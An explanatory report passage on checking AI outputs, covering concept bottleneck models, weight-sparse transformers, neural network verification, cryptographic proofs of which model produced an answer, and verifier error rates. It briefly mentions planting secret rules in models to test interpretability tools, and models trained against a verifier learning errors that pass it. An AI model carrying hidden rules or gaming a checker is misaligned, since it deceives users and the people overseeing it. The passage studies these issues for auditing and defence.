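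Testing investigators on models with known hidden behaviour would give a clearer result. Researchers could train some models to follow a secret rule on rare occasions, such as recommending one company's drug whenever two drugs are equally suitable, and mix them with honest models and networks that had learned nothing. Investigators who didn't know which was which would explain individual answers and estimate the chance that they had missed something that would have changed the answer. When they put that chance at five per cent, they should have missed something about one time in twenty, even with kinds of rules that the makers of the tools had never practised on. They should also decline to explain the networks that had learned nothing.

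## Networks designed to be understood or proved about

Probes, circuit tracing and readouts explain a network after its developers have trained it purely to perform well. Developers can also design a network to be easier to check from the start, by making it compute its answers from named concepts, removing most of its connections so that people can trace the rest, or training it so that a program can prove facts about its behaviour. The usual objection is that such a network will perform worse.

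### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced classifiers that work in two stages. In one example, the first stage takes an X-ray of a knee and estimates concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The second stage predicts the severity of the patient's arthritis from those estimates alone. If *x* is the image, *c* the list of concept values and *y* the answer, the calculation runs

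*x* → *c* → *y*,

with no direct route from *x* to *y*. A doctor who disagrees with a concept's value can correct it, and the second stage then recalculates the answer. When Koh and colleagues supplied the true values of just two concepts, the typical error in the severity score fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Such a correction works only if a concept's value means what its name suggests. The first stage usually outputs a probability, not a yes or no. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains that developers who train both stages together pass these probabilities to the second stage. Suppose the first stage outputs 0.91 for bone spurs when the rest of the joint is healthy and 0.97 when the cartilage is badly worn. A doctor reads both as meaning that bone spurs are present, but the second stage can use the difference to predict severity. Researchers call this leakage. If the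 doctor changes 0.91 to 1 because she is certain about the spurs, she also changes the information about the cartilage, and the answer may get worse. Koh and colleagues saw a version of this problem when corrections did not help a model trained with much more weight on the answer than on the concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if

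*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*),

where *c* is its true value and *ĉ* the value in the model. In other words, the model's value for "bone spurs" reveals more about the severity than the presence of bone spurs does. Concepts can also leak information about each other.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the average difference between the two sides for four designs. It was 0.052 for the original design and about twice that for two more elaborate ones. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts determine the answer. The measurements are also estimates. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their own measure depended on the classifier used to calculate it, and they tested it mainly on artificial data.

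*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain whatever form the concept values take, so rounding them to zero or one to remove the spare decimals may not stop it. A network could, for instance, mark an irrelevant concept as present whenever the arthritis is severe. Making the concepts statistically uncorrelated doesn't solve the problem either, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025).

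### Concepts in language models

A short list of concepts may be enough for knee X-rays, but nobody can list everything a language model needs for writing. If the list omits something that affects the answer, the second stage can't recover it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common remedy, a side channel of unnamed numbers that carries whatever the list misses. This restores accuracy but gives up the guarantee that the answer depends only on named concepts.

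*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported that its model classified text as accurately as an ordinary model, and extended the design to generating text. The version that generates text also has a side channel, and adversarial training removes information about the named concepts from that channel. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that concept bottleneck models need another language model to supply the concepts, and that developers have to build a new bottleneck model for each task.

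Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a general language model with eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. To build it, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into a library of concepts, and trained a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. A concept module sits between the main network and the final step that scores each possible token. Every score is an exact sum of contributions, so if the model writes "warfarin", a reader could see how much a concept for blood thinners added to that word's score.

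Unnamed parts of the sum also contribute to the scores, so Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates its case when it says that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The module is also only four per cent of the model. The other 96 per cent works out how strongly each concept applies. It is mostly an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and is no easier to follow than any other.

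On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about ten per cent of the average score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues' scaling study is better evidence, because it compared models with and without the concept module. Over a thousandfold range of computation, the module reduced performance by a small, constant amount, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. The developer reported all these figures.

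Guide Labs' February announcement of its model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented turning concepts up or down as a way to correct the model's behaviour without retraining. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on patient cases in which the model had to recognise emergencies and other hazards. Of 132 hazardous cases written by a doctor, the model caught 47 and missed 85. The best of five settings for the relevant concepts corrected 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 of the cases it had caught. Doing the same to randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones. The best setting was the one that switched the hazard concepts off, which suggests that they did not control the decision in the way their names imply.

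The test has weaknesses. A program scored the answers by looking for keywords, and Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, although the library covers general text, code and mathematics. Even so, steering an ordinary model of similar size through its activations worked better, correcting 19 of 79 misses and losing only 4 of 65 correct detections.

### Removing most of the connections

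A concept bottleneck does not make the main network easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to do so by removing connections. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight (a number that sets the strength of a connection) is nonzero, so each neuron draws on many others. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

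They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search procedure held as many parts of the network as it could at their average activation while keeping performance good. The parts it left free to vary formed the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

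The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit computes how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This implies that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is a much harder test of an explanation than fitting known answers. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial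 share of the surviving weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Part of the reason is that chips process scattered numbers more slowly. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits it has to use for scattered ones. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks like these are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger networks were more capable and easier to interpret, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

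Interpreting the circuits by hand also takes a lot of work for a small result. The researchers needed about a day for each of the three they interpreted. The circuits also don't pass the strictest test of completeness. They still work when everything outside them is frozen at its average activation, but it was much harder to get them to work when those parts were replaced with activations from other texts.

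Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. If this works for larger models, people could study an ordinary model through a sparse one, even though sparse models need more compute.

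### Passing intervals through a network

A circuit explains how a network handles a particular kind of input, and researchers check it on examples. A proof can cover every input in a range. The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and calculates limits for every value the network computes from them.

Suppose a layer takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Let *a* lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum then lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. In general, for a layer with weights *W* and constants *k*, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the centre μ and radius *r* of the new intervals as

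μ′ = *W*μ + *k* and *r*′ = |*W*|*r*,

where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here, all the values are positive, so it changes nothing.

In a second layer of the same kind, the second output is (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. But the interval method subtracts the intervals, which gives limits of 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This interval is correct but twice as wide as it should be, because the method combines a large *a* in one interval with a small *a* in the other, although both depend on the same *a*. This factor doubles with every two further layers, so after ten layers the interval is 32 times as wide as it should be, as long as the limits stay above zero. Even at the second layer, the method can't prove that 2*b* is always above 0.7, although this is true.

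Better verifiers track how each value depends on the inputs, and would get this example exactly right. They have more trouble with a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. They can use an approximation, which loosens the bounds, or split the problem into two cases and solve each one. Splitting 30 such neurons could produce over a billion cases.

Certified training tightens the bounds by changing the network. It penalises the worst answer that the calculated bounds allow, rather than the network's actual wrong answers as in ordinary training, so it favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. In the example, a network that just doubled *b* would give the same output with an exact interval. Favouring narrow intervals also limits what the network can learn. *CTBENCH* (2024) describes newer methods that reduce this effect, for example by training on smaller intervals around difficult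 inputs.

### What current verifiers can prove

The most common property is robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel in a picture changes by more than a small amount. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for image classifiers with certified training. The third column gives the share of test images that a network classified correctly and for which a verifier proved robustness within 1,000 seconds.

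| Network and largest change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories on which ordinary networks have long scored above 95 per cent. Training for robustness lowers accuracy even without proofs, so provability does not account for all of the loss. The wider network was more accurate but had fewer proofs, and the extra timeouts could explain the entire shortfall in proofs.

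Other problems in the competition come from engineering. One is to determine whether networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions ever give certain wrong advice. These networks have only five inputs and 13,000 weights. Others are to determine whether predictions for a power grid stay within its physical limits, or whether a controller keeps a machine in a safe state. The largest network, an image classifier from the last decade, has 138 million weights, but some of its 18 problems involve changing a single pixel. The two vision transformers are related to language models, but their proposers deliberately kept them small, with fewer than 80,000 weights each.

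In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), either by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. Because people chose these problems for a competition, the result is weak evidence about networks in everyday use.

The competition also includes classifiers that recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, or asking for medical advice. A separate language model first turns the question into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. The tested range is a box around the numbers for known rewordings of a question, so a new rewording could fall outside it.

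A proof about a network also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and a late bug in one tool caused 955 of these failures. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, came second and had no such failures. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that another program can check, as Lean checks proofs in mathematics.

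### Turning an explanation into a proof

Robustness proofs usually cover small changes to one input at a time and use little knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, using an explanation of its mechanism to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

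The transformers had all learned the same method. A single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that calculate a lower bound on accuracy from a network's parameters, and proved that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The programs assume that anything the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, so a mistaken explanation gives a low bound that is still valid.

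| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

Brute force runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The cubic proof requires compute that grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It uses a theorem that if this type of network gives the right answer for certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it also gives the right answer for the mixed inputs related to them. The sub-cubic proofs also rely on attention depending almost entirely on the size of a number, so they can treat many small numbers together.

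Much of the lost accuracy has the same cause as the loose intervals. A program can estimate the lowest possible value of *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*) with little computation by minimising the two terms separately, but it may then use a different *y* in each. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of *g* over *z*, which depends only on *y*, into the first term. Without this step, the bound was 34.9 per cent instead of 70.2 per cent.

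Gross and colleagues could not overcome what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation replaces each table of weights with a simpler one, and the small differences look like noise. In the real network, these errors mostly don't accumulate, but the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. For one product of four tables, this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy fell to almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the problem will be worse in deeper networks than theirs, which had one layer.

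Compact proofs may be more useful for now as a test of explanations. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave higher bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, and cites later work with them by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

### Does an interpretable design have to cost performance?

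How much performance an interpretable network loses, or how much extra computation it needs, seems to depend more on how much the design restricts the network than on the network's size. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that interpretable networks perform worse, or that the loss grows with size. Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and loses little performance, but it restricts only the last step and lets unnamed information through. Weight-sparse transformers restrict every connection and need at least 100 times the computation. Certified image classifiers lose many percentage points of accuracy on an easy task. Compact proofs leave the network unchanged, but they have worked only on tiny networks.

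As with the legibility tax, some loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if the explanation saves more time in checking than the extra mistakes take to fix. Basu and colleagues' result doesn't show whether named concepts can save that much time, because they tested whether changing the concepts corrects answers, not whether seeing them helps a doctor notice a wrong answer.

The most persuasive result for concept bottlenecks would be a language model that kept nearly all its accuracy with its unnamed channels frozen at their averages, and in which correcting concepts fixed far more answers than changing random ones. Weight-sparse models would become practical for narrow tasks if they needed only a few times the computation of an ordinary model, rather than a hundred times. For proofs, researchers need a way to show, without recalculating the whole network, that small unexplained errors stay small.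 Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead, which would be weaker than a proof. A bound that stayed close to the true accuracy as a network grew from one layer to four would be a bigger advance than a better bound for the same toy task.

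## Proving which model produced an answer

Proofs and tests of a network protect a user only if that network produces the answer. Someone who sends a prompt to a company's servers gets back only text. That text can look competent even if the company has switched to a cheaper model or compressed the promised one, or if an attacker has altered the reply.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, and found signs of undisclosed model substitution, weaker performance and different safety behaviour. The audit relied partly on tests that try to identify a model from its answers. A service that passes them may still be substituting another model, and these services often change models without notice.

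Provable inference replaces such guesswork with a certificate. The provider supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular model computed the reply.

### From a model to a short proof

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from all the model's weights. Finding a different set of weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the provider can't later swap the model unnoticed.

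For each request, the provider writes the model's computation as equations over a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If *p* is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. Additions and multiplications carry over directly, but other steps need extra equations. Suppose the model divides 75 by 16 and rounds down to 4. The provider records the remainder, 11, and proves that 75 = 16 × 4 + 11 and that 11 lies between 0 and 15.

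The full record is far too long to send and would reveal the weights, so the provider encodes it in a way that makes any mistake affect most of the encoding. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once, so comparing them at a random point will almost always expose the difference. Proof systems apply the same idea to more complicated curves. The provider commits to the encoded record, then reveals its values at a few random points. A hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, calculates these points from the commitment, so the provider can't choose points that would hide a mistake.

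The result is a zkSNARK, a short proof that anyone can check without interacting with the provider. It is also zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced the reply.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which a verifier can check cheaply with Freivalds' test. Suppose a provider claims that A times B is C:

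```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The last entry of C should be 50. To test the claim, the verifier picks two random numbers, say *r* = (2, 3), and calculates

B*r* = (5 × 2 + 6 × 3, 7 × 2 + 8 × 3) = (28, 38)

A(B*r*) = (28 + 2 × 38, 3 × 28 + 4 × 38) = (104, 236)

C*r* = (19 × 2 + 22 × 3, 43 × 2 + 51 × 3) = (104, 239).

The results differ, so C is wrong. The test would have missed this error only if the second random number had been zero. If the verifier draws its numbers from a field with *p* elements, it misses any given error with probability at most 1/*p*, so one test is enough when *p* is huge.

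For matrices this small, the test takes 12 multiplications, while computing the product takes only eight. But for matrices with *n* rows and columns, the test takes 3*n*² multiplications and computing the product takes *n*³, so the test saves more work as the matrices get larger.

Freivalds' test requires the matrices themselves, which users of a closed model don't have. Proof systems also check a random combination instead of every entry, but they do this on the committed, encoded values.

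### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a defence against substituted models and tampered replies. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model from Meta that anyone can download. They used a version that stores each weight in four bits, and they converted its arithmetic to whole numbers.

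Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks, and a router picks one of them for each token, so the model uses only about 17 billion weights at a time. According to 孙 (2026) in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, FlashProve proves only the chosen blocks' computation and that the router chose correctly, without revealing which blocks it chose.

According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, then needs about 58 seconds to prove one request of 1,024 tokens, or 223 seconds for a batch of 24, which is about 110 tokens a second. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds using 24 threads or 21 seconds using one.

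The 110 tokens include the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only one output token, by showing that the model had given it the highest score. Proving every token of a reply took no measurable extra time, but the speed was about 39 tokens a second when only reply tokens were counted.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needed for prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, on the same requests. At the heaviest load tested, it took about 94 times as much. Generating a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the ratio would probably be lower for requests with long replies.

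The FlashProve release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in the proof assistant Lean. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean verifier accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people still have to compare them. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it could make proofs of true claims fail or leak information about the weights, but it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

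FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, or about two pages of text. A 200-page hospital record would need more than a hundred times that. 孙 also lists differences in arithmetic as a limitation. If a provider serves the model with ordinary decimal arithmetic, its reply may differ slightly from the whole-number version's, and an honest reply could fail the check. The proof also arrives after the reply, so the user may already have acted on it.

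### Earlier proof systems

A few years ago, researchers could prove only parts of a language model's computation. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepProve* that zkLLM (2024) focused on particular components and that zkGPT (2025) was a partial implementation for a single token. Their system covers every token of a reply, but they tested it on GPT-2 and Gemma 3, which are much smaller than Maverick.

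The table also takes its information on zkLLM from *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), and on a 2025 preprint and the company Attestable from *Cryptographic proofs over inference* (noze). 孙 gives the figures for VerInf, an earlier open-source system that also produced proofs for Maverick.

| System | Model | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | About 15 minutes | – | – |
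| Preprint, 2025 | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token, one processor core | – | – |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | – | 1–3.7 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53–77 tokens per second | 4–8 MB | 0.2–0.6 seconds |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds |

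These speeds don't give a rate of progress because the hardware differs too much. VerInf, for example, ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. But the drop in checking time for Maverick, from most of a day to 17 seconds, is far too large for hardware to explain. This drop matters most to users, who gain nothing from a certificate that takes longer to check than to produce.

Attestable's figures look better than FlashProve's in some respects, with smaller proofs, faster checks and a limit of 16,000 tokens. But noze pointed out in August that Attestable had not named its proof system or published anything that outsiders could run. Anyone can download and test FlashProve.

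### Why rerunning a request is hard

An auditor with access to the weights could rerun some requests and compare the results, but the same model can give different results for the same prompt, even when it always picks the most likely token.

Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many units, and the way it splits them depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the text may then diverge. So if a provider's output doesn't match what the claimed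 model produces when rerun, the provider can blame rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this variation isn't random. Two widely used programs for running models gave bit-for-bit identical results when Cankaya fixed the GPU type, software versions, weight format, batch size (the number of requests processed together) and the way the model was split across GPUs. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The one exception was certain code for unpacking compressed weights, in which processing units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

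A provider would therefore need to record only one extra number per step, the batch size, since the other conditions rarely change. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It reproduced blocks of a small model exactly, matching all 71 million intermediate values compared in one test, so an auditor might not need the same chips. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the type that most leading developers use.

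Other developers have removed the dependence on batch size instead. Cankaya reports that a 2025 method from Thinking Machines Lab processed about 20 per cent fewer tokens per second, while DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for its V4 models in 2026.

An auditor doesn't have to rerun everything. If a provider falsifies a share *q* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one false record is

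1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

If a provider alters *q* = 0.1 per cent of its replies and an auditor checks *k* = 3,200 of them at random, the chance of catching at least one altered reply is 96 per cent, however many millions of requests the provider handles. Sampling is a good defence against a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it would probably miss a single altered reply to a patient's doctor. The auditor also needs the model's weights and the sampled prompts, and those prompts may include medical records.

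### Fingerprints and secure hardware

An auditor can compare fingerprints of the model's activations, allowing for small rounding differences, instead of requiring identical results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reported that its fingerprints detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision in its tests, without false alarms and across different types of GPU.

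*DiFR* (2025) offers two methods. The first checks whether the tokens are consistent with the claimed model. It needs no other data from the provider, but both sides must use the same random seed to pick tokens. In the second, the provider and the auditor compress the activations by multiplying them by the same random matrix, then compare the few resulting numbers. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the second method could detect almost perfectly, from only two output tokens, that a provider had compressed a model to four-bit precision.

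Both approaches still need a trusted party that has the weights to repeat the computation. Their accuracy is also known only from experiments, so a provider who designs a substitute model to match the fingerprints might evade detection more often than the substitutes tested. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) combines fingerprints with methods for computing on private data. One of its protocols ran 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method of the time on a single pass through Llama-2-7B, but it provides weaker guarantees.

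Secure hardware avoids repeating the computation. A chip measures the software it loads and signs a report, which the user or a key server compares with the approved version. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, gives a server its credentials only after such a check. The method is available today, but users have to trust the chip's maker and the approved software. noze notes that Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters when users distrust the provider, because the provider owns the machines.

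### When the origin of an answer matters

A response can be false even if its proof is valid. If a patient's record lists "5 mg" and the approved model writes "50 mg", the proof still holds because the committed weights produced the mistake. The proof also applies only to a particular input, so the user has to know the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider added. Finally, a commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show that they belong to the advertised model. A provider could commit to a cheap model and advertise it as an expensive one, so someone has to evaluate the committed model.

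When people can't check each answer, they rely on earlier tests of the model, so it matters whether that model produced the answers. They can check an answer that has its own certificate, such as a greatest common divisor, without knowing which model produced it. *AViD Workshop 2026* considers proof of the model version feasible and commercially useful, because it would let users and auditors check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated. A developer could also use it to detect tampering with its own servers.

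Companies could also prove what they had done with a model. A software company could prove that a particular model had spent a million tokens looking for flaws in an update and found none. At FlashProve's speed, that proof would take about two and a half hours on one H100, though the 1,024-token limit would confine the model to tiny pieces of code. Governments that wanted to slow AI development could require companies to prove that they were using their chips to answer requests. But as 孙 points out, such proofs can't rule out that a company is also training new models.

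Proving a single important answer already costs little. In a batch of 24, each request takes about nine seconds of GPU time, which costs less than a cent if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Proving every answer would be prohibitively expensive, because an overhead of 72 would multiply a service's GPU bill by 73. Providers could instead commit to every reply and prove a random one per cent on request, but this would still add 72 per cent to the bill. If the overhead fell to ten, such spot checks would add only ten per cent, which many customers might accept. Proving every reply for no more than double the ordinary cost would require an overhead of one or less. A hospital would also need proofs that cover a whole patient record and match the arithmetic of the model it uses.

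## Who does the checking, and how often they are wrong

A sound cryptographic verifier almost never accepts a false proof. But people and language models check most AI outputs, and both make mistakes. The value of their approval depends on how often they accept wrong answers, how often they reject right ones, and what share of the answers they check is right.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

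Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are right, it accepts 95 of those and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 68 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. If only ten are right, it accepts nine or ten of those and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 16 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. To raise that to 95 per cent, it could accept only about one in 2,000 wrong answers.

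When a model generates new answers until one passes the check, an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. More attempts only make it more likely that some answer passes. When problems vary in difficulty, retrying lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model answers the easy ones correctly half the time and the hard ones one per cent of the time. With one attempt per problem, 87 per cent of the accepted answers are right, because few answers to the hard problems pass. If the model retries until every problem has an accepted answer, only 56 per cent are right.

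*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in code, using a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a larger, hidden set to find incorrect programs that had passed. Among programs that passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they retried. When the researchers counted the harm done by wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

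Training a model against the verifier can raise the verifier's error rate, because the reward also reinforces wrong answers that pass. Suppose training doubles the share of right answers from 10 to 20 per cent, but also teaches the model kinds of error that the verifier misses, so that 30 per cent of wrong answers now pass. The verifier then accepts 43 per cent of answers instead of 14, but the chance that an accepted answer is right drops from 68 to 44 per cent. The model's own accuracy can also fall, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment when there was no critic.

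### What explanations and citations do to readers

Developers often add explanations to help people catch errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can trace it in seconds. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, that drawing helps little, because the reader would also need the shortest paths to the other two.

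Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies to find cases where people working with an AI did better than either alone. They did not do better in 21 cases but did in five, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. In the other three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

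A later experiment supports them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people each judge 15 AI answers about articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved by matching words, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

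| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% | 89% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 | 84% | 19% | 91% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% | 79% |

The groups had similar overall accuracy, between 81 and 86 per cent, but participants given explanations were much worse at catching wrong answers. On that measure, they scored 1.18 standard deviations below those given the full article and 1.78 below those given passages. Both gaps are very large for this kind of experiment. The test was harsh because the model was prompted to justify the answer, while participants were told that a different AI would check it.

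*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions while looking at an AI's answer, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI.

| Added to the AI's answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
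|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more whether or not the AI was right, while links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which partly explains the high agreement with wrong answers. Some explanations contradicted themselves, but people still agreed with those answers 70 per cent of the time. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

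The links could have helped more, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but opened none. Part of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links.

Citations can mislead readers who don't open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random, and that trust was lower when people checked them. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), many participants still relied too much on the chatbot even though 87 per cent used a fact-checking tool at least once, and some used the chatbot itself to verify information. On this evidence, developers should put the relevant passage next to the claim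 and let readers judge whether it supports the claim.

### Models as verifiers

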